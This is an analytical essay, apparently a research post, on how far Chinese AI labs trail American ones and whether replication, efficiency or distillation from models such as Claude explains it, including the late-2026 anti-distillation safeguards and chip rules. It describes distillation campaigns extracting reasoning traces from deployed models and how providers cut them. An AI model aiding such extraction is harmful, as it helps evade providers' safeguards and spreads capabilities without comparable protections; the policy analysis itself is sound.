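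Chinese labs have therefore not made up for most of their missing compute. They have ten times less physical compute than American labs and still have 4.3 times less effective compute, which leaves only a factor of 2.3 to explain. The table gives this factor for other lags and compute gaps.

| Lag | 3.5 times less compute | 8 times less | 10 times less | 20 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
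| 7 months | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 9 months | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Parrack estimates a 3.5-fold compute gap between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. The national gap is roughly eightfold, and a twentyfold gap is plausible for MiniMax or Z.AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. The shortest lag in Epoch AI's series is four months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) recently warned of a lag of up to nine months.

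A remainder below one means the Chinese lab gets less out of its compute than the American lab does. For a company as large as ByteDance or Alibaba, there may be nothing left to explain.

Kimi K3 is the hardest case to explain. SCSP cites a comparison on Epoch AI's index that put it five points behind Claude Fable 5. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that gap amounts to a little over four months. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much compute it has, but a start-up could easily have a tenth as much as Anthropic or less. If so, its algorithms and data would have to be at least four times as good as Anthropic's, or K3's scores would have to overstate its ability.

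The remainder depends more on the lag and the compute gap than on the assumed growth rate. Shortening the lag from nine months to four nearly triples it, and widening the compute gap from 3.5-fold to 20-fold multiplies it almost sixfold. With a seven-month lag and a tenfold compute gap, the remainder would be 3.5 if the frontier grew sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, and 1.6 if it grew 24-fold.

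Neither gap is known precisely. Labs release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. As scaling01 explains, the measured lag depends on whether an analyst compares the Chinese model with the nearest American model above it, the nearest one below it or a smooth trend line. Changing the lag by one month changes the remainder by about a fifth. Benchmark tuning also changes the measured lag. If Chinese models trailed by nine months but tuning made it look like seven, the remainder would appear to be 2.3 instead of 1.6.

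Analysts also disagree about whether the compute gap has grown, and therefore about whether the remainder has changed. Azhar and Petrovic think the national gap grew from threefold in 2023 to nearly eightfold by early 2026. If the lag stayed at seven months, the remainder rose from 0.7 to 1.9, so Chinese labs went from using their compute less well than American labs to using it almost twice as well. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, in which case Chinese labs only had to improve as fast as American ones to keep the lag the same.

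### What is in the four-to-sevenfold estimate?

Azhar and Petrovic give a higher estimate, that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. They call this advantage an "efficiency moat" in the Chinese translation of their essay, published on Huxiu.

The calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which describes how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Anything the law doesn't explain counts as efficiency, including distillation, quick imitation of other labs' ideas, benchmark tuning and any uncounted compute.

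The factor of four to seven also includes progress that both countries made after 2023. If methods became three times as efficient each year, 15 to 21 months of ordinary progress would produce the whole factor. A Chinese lab with no advantage over its American rivals could therefore achieve it by keeping its methods up to date. The remainder of about two from the effective-compute calculation is a better guide to the dispute because it compares Chinese and American labs at the same date.

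Keeping up to date was still an achievement, since the leading American labs publish little about their best models and Chinese labs had to rediscover some of what those labs knew. But it doesn't give most Chinese labs a lasting advantage over rivals, because they publish their methods.

Azhar and Petrovic compare the Chinese labs with Toyota, which developed a cheaper way of making cars when steel was expensive and capital was scarce, and eventually beat Detroit's carmakers on cost and quality. This comparison is a better argument for a lasting advantage than their number is, because an American lab can copy an attention formula in a few weeks but would need longer to acquire the habits of a company that has always been short of chips.

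### Three ways to keep up with less compute

Epoch AI considers three sources of efficiency that might help a lab with little compute more than a lab with a lot: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

#### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to invent at least as much as labs with less, because researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale. It accepts that a shortage gives a lab more reason to gamble on a radical design, and cites DeepSeek's compressed attention cache as a good idea from a lab short of compute. Some inventions also save more compute as training runs get larger, so they give the biggest advantage to the labs with the biggest runs. The transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, is one example.

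Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Epoch AI also points out that the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than the cost of experiments because, as Epoch AI concedes, a discovery at a rich lab may not have needed much compute. But it makes it harder to argue that scarcity is the main source of big ideas. Original ideas that bring tenfold savings are also rare, and the only possible example Epoch AI names is the reasoning model, which OpenAI developed.

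This argument is about labs in general, and a particular company can beat the odds, as Moonshot may have done with Kimi K3.

#### Replicating known methods

A lab can learn from a rival without using the outputs of the rival's models. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and they can often work out how a system was built from the little that its maker reveals. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile.

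Its best-documented case comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, drew wide attention before the company published its details. A small academic team knew the system's general outline but not its exact architecture or training method. Within seven months the team built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took half as much training compute. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, several labs likewise built their own within months, some with several times less compute.

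Epoch AI doubts that replication can offset a tenfold gap. A lab that understood a new model on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leaders kept advancing. The leaders can also borrow knowledge from other labs, and borrowing hasn't saved MiniMax and Z.AI most of the cost of experiments.

In the effective-compute formula, a lab that copies every American method perfectly has a remainder of one, because its algorithms are as good as the Americans'. Replication alone therefore can't produce a remainder of 2.3 or four.

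Avoiding dead ends that American labs have already hit can explain a little more of the catching up if the compute gap refers to whole budgets. Suppose an American lab uses a tenth of its compute on the final training run, and a Chinese lab can use a fifth because it avoids some of those dead ends. A tenfold gap in total compute would then be only a fivefold gap in training compute. But for R1 and o1, the only pair of models that Epoch AI compares directly, the gap in training compute was about tenfold.

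Replication probably still did more than anything else to keep Chinese labs from falling far behind. If American methods became three times as efficient each year, a Chinese lab that had kept its early-2023 methods would have been 27 times less efficient than its American rivals by early 2026. That is far more than the factor of two to four that distillation and original engineering are needed to explain. Chinese labs rediscovered some of those methods and invented others, but many of the basic ideas were already public.

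Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also argues that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, by publication or theft, and that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2 gave strong evidence of a Chinese advantage in efficiency. K2 predates K3, so the claim about efficiency may be out of date.

American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. For example, the coding company Cursor based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to Azhar and Petrovic. Building on a model also gives a company reason to study how it works.

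#### Training on the leaders' models

Epoch AI considers distillation the most convincing of the three explanations because it mainly helps the labs that are behind. A weaker lab can train a model on Claude's answers, but Anthropic has no stronger public model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that distillation narrows the compute gap severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. That estimate is based on experiments with fairly small models.

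If "several" means three, distillation alone would more than account for the remainder in the average case. Dividing 2.3 by three leaves about 0.8, so Chinese labs could be somewhat less efficient than American ones in every other respect and still trail by only seven months. K3's remainder is 4.4, so other advantages would still have to account for a factor of about 1.5.

But three is probably too high here, because it measures the gain over training without a teacher, and American labs have teachers too. They train on the outputs of their own unreleased models and buy solutions from human experts. The formula should use how much more a Chinese lab gains from Claude than Anthropic gains from its own best models and hired experts, but no one has measured that. Leading labs can also limit what others learn by not releasing their strongest models.

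### Does the timing favour one explanation?

Epoch AI notes that replication and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, while original inventions could take it into the lead. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since at least 2023. This might be because Chinese labs have relied on replication and distillation, but a steady compute gap would also keep a lab behind. In the formula, the lag stays the same if $G$ and $R$ do, whatever $R$ consists of. SCSP, whose main concern is distillation, accepts that benchmark data alone can't separate Chinese labs' own progress from gains due to distillation.

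The history of the gap is slightly more informative. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's chart, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The agencies date the copying campaigns from at least late 2024, too late to explain most of that drop, though labs may have trained on ChatGPT's outputs earlier. R1 itself could fit either explanation. OpenAI's o1 was writing long reasoning traces before R1 came out, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting them, although o1 isn't on the agencies' list. But DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, so R1 may have been mainly a quick replication of an idea, with or without copied traces.

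By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about nine points. It was down to five in July 2026, after Chinese labs had allegedly collected much more data from Claude. Distillation may have played a larger role in 2026 than in 2025, but the narrowing could also be due to a good new architecture at Moonshot. K3's score isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

### What do people who train models think?

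Lambert doubts both popular explanations. He thinks Chinese labs are only slightly more efficient, and he doesn't think distillation is crucial. He adds in Interconnects that it would be hard to measure how much distillation changes the time lag.

If both effects are small, the remainder has to be close to one. With an eightfold compute gap and a nine-month lag, it is 1.2. Lambert has put the lag on benchmarks at six to nine months and thinks the tests make Chinese models look closer than they are, so his views are consistent with each other. They are harder to reconcile with K3, which came out five months after he wrote about distillation. If K3's developer had a tenth of the compute, the model's true lag would have to be about 11 months to keep the remainder near one.

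One researcher, whose own company trains on other models' outputs, goes further than Lambert and thinks distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The researcher argues that a lab that lost access to Claude could start from its own model's successful attempts instead. This is a good argument that Chinese labs could manage without distillation, but a less convincing estimate of how much they have gained from it, because a lab can benefit greatly from something it could replace.

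Kevin Xu, an investor who visited the Chinese labs with Azhar and Petrovic, thinks the answer differs from company to company. He writes in Interconnected that labs distil mainly because they lack good data. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no large parent company to supply it, while ByteDance has its videos and Xiaomi has data from its devices. Xu expects that cutting off distillation completely would set labs back temporarily and hurt the independent ones most.

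Xu wrote that Anthropic had not caught any of the big technology companies distilling. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of by far the largest distillation campaign, which shows that a lab with a rich parent company can still want Claude's outputs. This doesn't refute Xu's argument about dependence, because Alibaba can afford to collect far more than it needs.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give distillation more weight. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, they single it out among the things Chinese labs get from the United States because they think its influence is plausibly significant and comparatively easy to address. How easy it is to address matters for policy but isn't evidence that the effect is large.

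These judgements differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI's estimate of a factor of several is a weak guess, and Lambert doesn't deny that copied data can help a lab catch up faster on a particular skill. Given these judgements and the calculation, replication of shared methods seems to have contributed most since 2023. Distillation and original engineering may each have added a factor of one to three, but the evidence is too thin to rank the two for the Chinese labs as a group.

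### Why can't the shares be added up?

The terms in the formula multiply, so the catching up can't simply be split into shares such as 60% from copying and 40% from efficiency. Suppose a lab's remainder of four consists of a factor of two from better algorithms and a factor of two from distilled data. Removing either one would halve the lab's effective compute, and removing both would divide it by four.

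At 12-fold growth a year, effective compute doubles about every 3.3 months. The lab in this example would therefore fall about 3.3 months further behind without its algorithms, and another 3.3 months without the distilled data. If distillation gave a threefold gain instead, losing it would set the lab back about 5.3 months.

Even this wrongly treats the factors as independent. Claude's answers are more useful to a lab with a strong base model, and they can help the lab start reinforcement learning on problems its model almost never solves. An efficient attention design then lets the lab run more attempts at those problems. Some of the gain comes only from combining these factors, so there is no correct way to divide it among them.

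Distillation can also stand in for other things a lab might have paid for:

- It can replace compute. To make synthetic data for the American model Olmo 3, the developers used millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer and Microsoft's cloud, according to Lambert. DeepSeek's whole training run for V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours.
- It can replace expert labour. American labs buy worked solutions from specialised companies, but Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team there told him that it had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. He thinks this would be fairly easy to fix if demand grew.
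- It can replace research time, because a lab can use a rival's model to get started in a field where it has no training process of its own.

How much distillation contributed therefore depends on what the lab would have done without it. If Alibaba would have hired experts and got the same result, distillation saved it money but didn't improve the model. If MiniMax couldn't have afforded experts, distillation made its model better.

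tilmanr and Schaeffer divide the contributions another way, separating capabilities based on China's own compute, talent and data from those that depend on the United States. The second group includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and researchers who return to China. In the effective-compute formula, smuggled chips count as physical compute, and a method that a researcher brings home from California counts as a better algorithm. A model could therefore depend heavily on the United States without having been trained on any of Claude's output.

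### Which data would separate them?

The labs could reduce the uncertainty considerably by disclosing figures they already have. To show how much physical compute a model took, they would need to disclose all the chip-hours behind it, including those on rented chips and those used for failed experiments or to generate synthetic data.

The best measure of a lab's algorithms would be how well its base models of different sizes predict the same unseen text, plotted against the compute used to train them. Most copied answers enter the training data after pretraining, so they would have little effect on this curve if the lab had filtered AI-written pages out of its pretraining data. To help measure distillation, a lab could disclose how many training tokens came from each outside model, at which stage it used them, and the results of any tests in which it left them out.

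Figures from Chinese labs alone wouldn't be enough, because the remainder is a ratio comparing Chinese and American methods. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would also have to publish the same curve for one of its own recent models.

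## What has happened since US labs made copying harder?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI sharply reduced how much of their models' reasoning outsiders could extract, and at least one Chinese flagship model is late partly for that reason. Test scores don't yet show Chinese models falling further behind, but most of the training for the models Chinese labs released by early December probably happened before the change. A new US chip rule also arrived before the effects of the change could show.

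### How much did the safeguards cut?

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Both figures probably describe the same measurement, since a tenfold fall is a 90% reduction and a hundredfold fall is a 99% reduction.

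Anthropic measured this on its own platform and calls the evidence early. It can count only the extraction it detects, and its figures don't cover GPT, Gemini or Grok.

The difference between a 90% and a 99% cut also matters a great deal. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If exchanges fell in the same proportion as the data, Alibaba would still get 1.5 to 15 million in a similar period. The higher figure is more than the 13 million Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February, and Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the data MiniMax and Moonshot had collected by then could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Z.AI's 3.4 million exchanges would shrink to between 34,000 and 340,000, so the same percentage cut could leave Alibaba with a useful dataset and Z.AI with very little.

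*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports its progress against distillation"; 许, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tested how much full reasoning traces help a student model. A model trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the public test of software fixes, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini was similar in CAISI's tests. Both of Anthropic's student models learned from Claude, so the 8.6-point difference measures what full traces add over summaries, not everything a lab gains from Claude. A lab with only summaries might also recover some of the loss through reinforcement learning (RL).

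OpenAI took similar steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes how the company stopped an operation it had traced back to early July. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes the company's wider defences. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). These results don't show how much data distillers were getting in practice.

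### What does each explanation predict?

The effective-compute formula gives a rough idea of how far a lab should slip. Solving it for the lag in months gives

$$L = \frac{12\,\ln(G/R)}{\ln g}$$

where, as before, $G$ is the compute gap, $R$ the Chinese lab's advantage in algorithms and data, and $g$ the American frontier's yearly growth, assumed to be 12-fold.

If copying is central to Chinese development, blocking it should lower $R$ and lengthen the lag even if the compute gap stays the same. Losing a threefold gain from distillation would set a lab back more than five months, which should be visible in the scores, but losing a 1.5-fold gain would set it back only two months, which chance variation in release dates could easily hide.

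The damage should also be uneven across skills. In February, Anthropic listed agentic coding and tool use among the skills Moonshot and MiniMax wanted from Claude. If those skills came largely from Claude, Chinese models should slip most in them and least in school mathematics, where a lab can check answers automatically and has plenty of other sources of training data.

If efficiency is the main reason Chinese labs narrowed the gap, the safeguards against copying should make little difference, and the labs' lag should grow or shrink with the compute gap. Doubling the compute gap would add about 3.3 months to the lag, probably across most skills.

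In Interconnected, Kevin Xu makes a third prediction, that the setback will be temporary and worst for independent labs. This depends on China building the data industry it lacks. Selling training data has low margins and few barriers to entry, and Xu considers such an industry far easier to establish than domestic production of the most advanced chipmaking machines. If he is right, the lag should grow and then shrink again as Chinese labs find other sources of data. The first few months after the cut are too short a period to distinguish this from lasting dependence on American models.

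### Have Chinese models fallen further behind?

The scores so far provide little evidence about the safeguards' effect. The table lists the main Chinese releases since September and two planned models. The scores are from the older version of the Artificial Analysis index and the harder version introduced in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both.

| Model | Release | Training the cut could have affected | Result |
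|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September | very little | 45 (older index), 32 (harder index) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | perhaps the last rounds | 55 (older index), 46 (harder index) |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | perhaps the last rounds | no score here; Z.AI claims large efficiency gains |
| GLM-5.5 | planned for November, now late | much of the later training | – |
| Kimi K4 | perhaps mid-2027 | probably all of the later training | – |

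Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind Claude on the older index and 12 behind on the harder one. The same model produced both results, so the wider gap isn't an effect of the safeguards, though anyone comparing a September score with a November one could mistake it for that. The comparison of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 that SCSP cites doesn't show the safeguards' effect either, because both models came out before the cut.

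Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The release was delayed partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The person said Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

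This is some of the best evidence yet that a Chinese lab depended on American outputs for a flagship model, but it comes from one anonymous source, and "partly" could mean a little or a lot. A delay also shows only that Z.AI had planned to use the data, and the lab might eventually find a substitute.

GLM-5.4, which Z.AI did bring out in November, is based on a 750-billion-parameter model that the company already had. According to Z.AI, changes to the design make it as capable as models three to four times its size, with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm that, it would be a good example of a lab making up for a shortage with better engineering.

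Moonshot's main problem is access to computing power. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the usual six months between major models to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The company is now looking for suppliers in Europe and plans to evaluate Chinese processors, according to Radar Digital.

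Slower releases alone would put Moonshot further behind. If each new model trailed the frontier by five months at release, Moonshot's lag would average eight months with releases six months apart and 11 months with releases 12 months apart, because the lag grows by a month every month until the next release. The national lag would grow less if another Chinese lab released a better model in the meantime.

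Z.AI and Moonshot are both independent labs, which fits Xu's prediction. But they also have little compute of their own, so the chip rule would probably hurt them too.

### Where does the nine-month forecast come from?

On 27 November, Ahmed warned in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, which matches an estimate from inside DeepSeek. According to The News International, researchers there estimated in October that their lag behind the best American models could grow from roughly three to six months to nine if they lost all access to distillation. That estimate is second-hand and assumes a complete cut-off, which hasn't happened.

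It is still valuable, because people inside a Chinese lab are better placed than outsiders to know what the lab gets from American models, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it to one another. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, an extra three to six months is equivalent to having 1.9 to 3.5 times less of it. That is close to Epoch AI's guess that distillation is worth a several-fold increase in compute.

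The estimate also allows for good engineering. With a tenth of the leaders' compute and equally good methods and data, DeepSeek would trail by about 11 months. If it would trail by only nine without distillation, something else must be giving it an advantage equivalent to about 1.6 times as much compute. On these assumptions, DeepSeek's own engineering helps, but distillation helps more. DeepSeek's actual compute gap is unknown, and if it were eightfold, the 1.6 would fall to 1.2.

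A nine-month lag wouldn't be unprecedented either, since the average on Epoch AI's index is only two months shorter. The forecast is more consistent with distillation contributing a lot than with the agencies' claim that copying is the core of these firms' strategy.

### Why isn't the test clean yet?

The two restrictions came too close together for their effects to be easily separated. The first of Anthropic's new measures applied from about the end of August, and the chip rule took effect about 80 days later, on 19 November. That is long enough for a round of fine-tuning and RL, but hardly long enough for a lab to plan, train and test a new flagship. OpenAI published its results the day after the chip rule began. If GLM-5.5 disappoints next year, its score won't show whether losing training data or losing access to chips hurt Z.AI more.

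American compute is also growing, so the compute gap could widen over the winter even without the new rule. A longer lag would then fit both explanations.

Chinese labs also kept the data they collected before the cut. Alibaba had allegedly made enough exchanges by July to fill several large fine-tuning sets, and Anthropic's actions in September cannot remove them. The data's value should decline as American models improve, so any effect of the cut may appear gradually. Open-weight models can also serve as teachers, as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did for the American model Olmo 3.

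The number of Chinese labs makes the national lag an especially poor measure of the effect of making copying harder. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that dozens of companies can build competitive models, so China doesn't depend on any one of them. If Moonshot fell behind and ByteDance took its place, the gap between the two countries' best models might not change. Comparing labs that relied heavily on Claude with labs that didn't would be more informative, provided the comparison also accounted for how much compute each had lost.

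### What follows for policy?

Limiting access to American models should do the most to preserve the US lead if copying matters most, but chip controls should do more if compute matters most. Lambert argued in Interconnects in February that restricting chip sales would have a far greater effect than restricting distillation, which he thought almost impossible to stop completely. Labs need their own compute for RL, and getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

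His argument about RL is stronger than his argument about enforcement, which looks weaker than it did in February. Anthropic seems to have blocked at least 90% of the extraction it can see, while SemiAnalysis estimates that large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite years of controls.

The two policies also reinforce each other, because copying partly substitutes for compute. A lab that loses access to Claude can generate examples with its own models, but that uses chips it needs for RL. Anthropic wants both kinds of restriction. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July the company blamed distillation for the rapid narrowing of the gap and asked for tighter export controls.

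If scarcity made Chinese labs efficient, chip controls have partly worked against the US. How much depends on how much of the labs' advantage in methods and data came from scarcity. With the controls, Chinese labs trailed by seven months. Suppose that without them the compute gap would have been fourfold instead of tenfold, since American labs would still have had more money. If Chinese labs would have had the same 2.3-fold advantage in methods and data anyway, they would have trailed by only 2.6 months, so the controls added more than four months to the US lead. If scarcity produced the entire advantage, they would have trailed by 6.7 months, so the controls added only about ten days and helped create cheap models that compete with American ones. The actual effect is probably between these extremes, because some of the advantage comes from distillation and many of the methods were already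 public.

Defending models is difficult in a different way, because one company can't do it alone. In February, Anthropic called for coordinated action by industry and policymakers. In October, according to 许, it urged other developers and hosting platforms to build defences too, because distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI supports this point by listing campaigns against four American companies' models. Moonshot has reportedly already turned to Google's and Meta's models.

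Companies have a financial reason not to cooperate. Distillers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, each trillion would bring in $4 million if all input and $20 million if all output. A rival that doesn't block distillers can collect that money, while blocking them benefits every American lab. This is a reasonable argument for common rules, whatever Anthropic's other motives.

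The main government measure since September is the Commerce Department's November rule, which targets chips rather than models by restricting the overseas computing power that Chinese companies can rent. Nvidia has reportedly suspended server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries. The Business Times reports that some Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Any such switch from a Chinese lab to an American one widens the compute gap by taking computing power from the first and giving it to the second.

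Some researchers think Washington should first find out how much distillation contributes to Chinese labs' progress. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that the evidence of distillation by Chinese companies was strong, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to determine how much it contributes before they lock in new restrictions on models. Xu suggests that allowing some distillation might even help keep a competitor behind, on the theory that a student model can't surpass its teacher. That theory is doubtful because, as Lambert points out in Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Opus, the larger model Anthropic had distilled it from.

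tilmanr and Schaeffer care less about the present lag than about what would happen if American companies deliberately slowed down to work on safety. Chinese labs' own compute, talent and data would then decide how quickly they caught up, along with whatever they could still get from the United States.

Anthropic wants to block distillation for safety reasons as well as competitive ones. It argues that distilled models approach the frontier without comparably strong safeguards, and it alleges that Z.AI copied American models' hacking abilities. A model that can help attack computer systems is dangerous even if it comes out nine months after its American counterpart instead of four.
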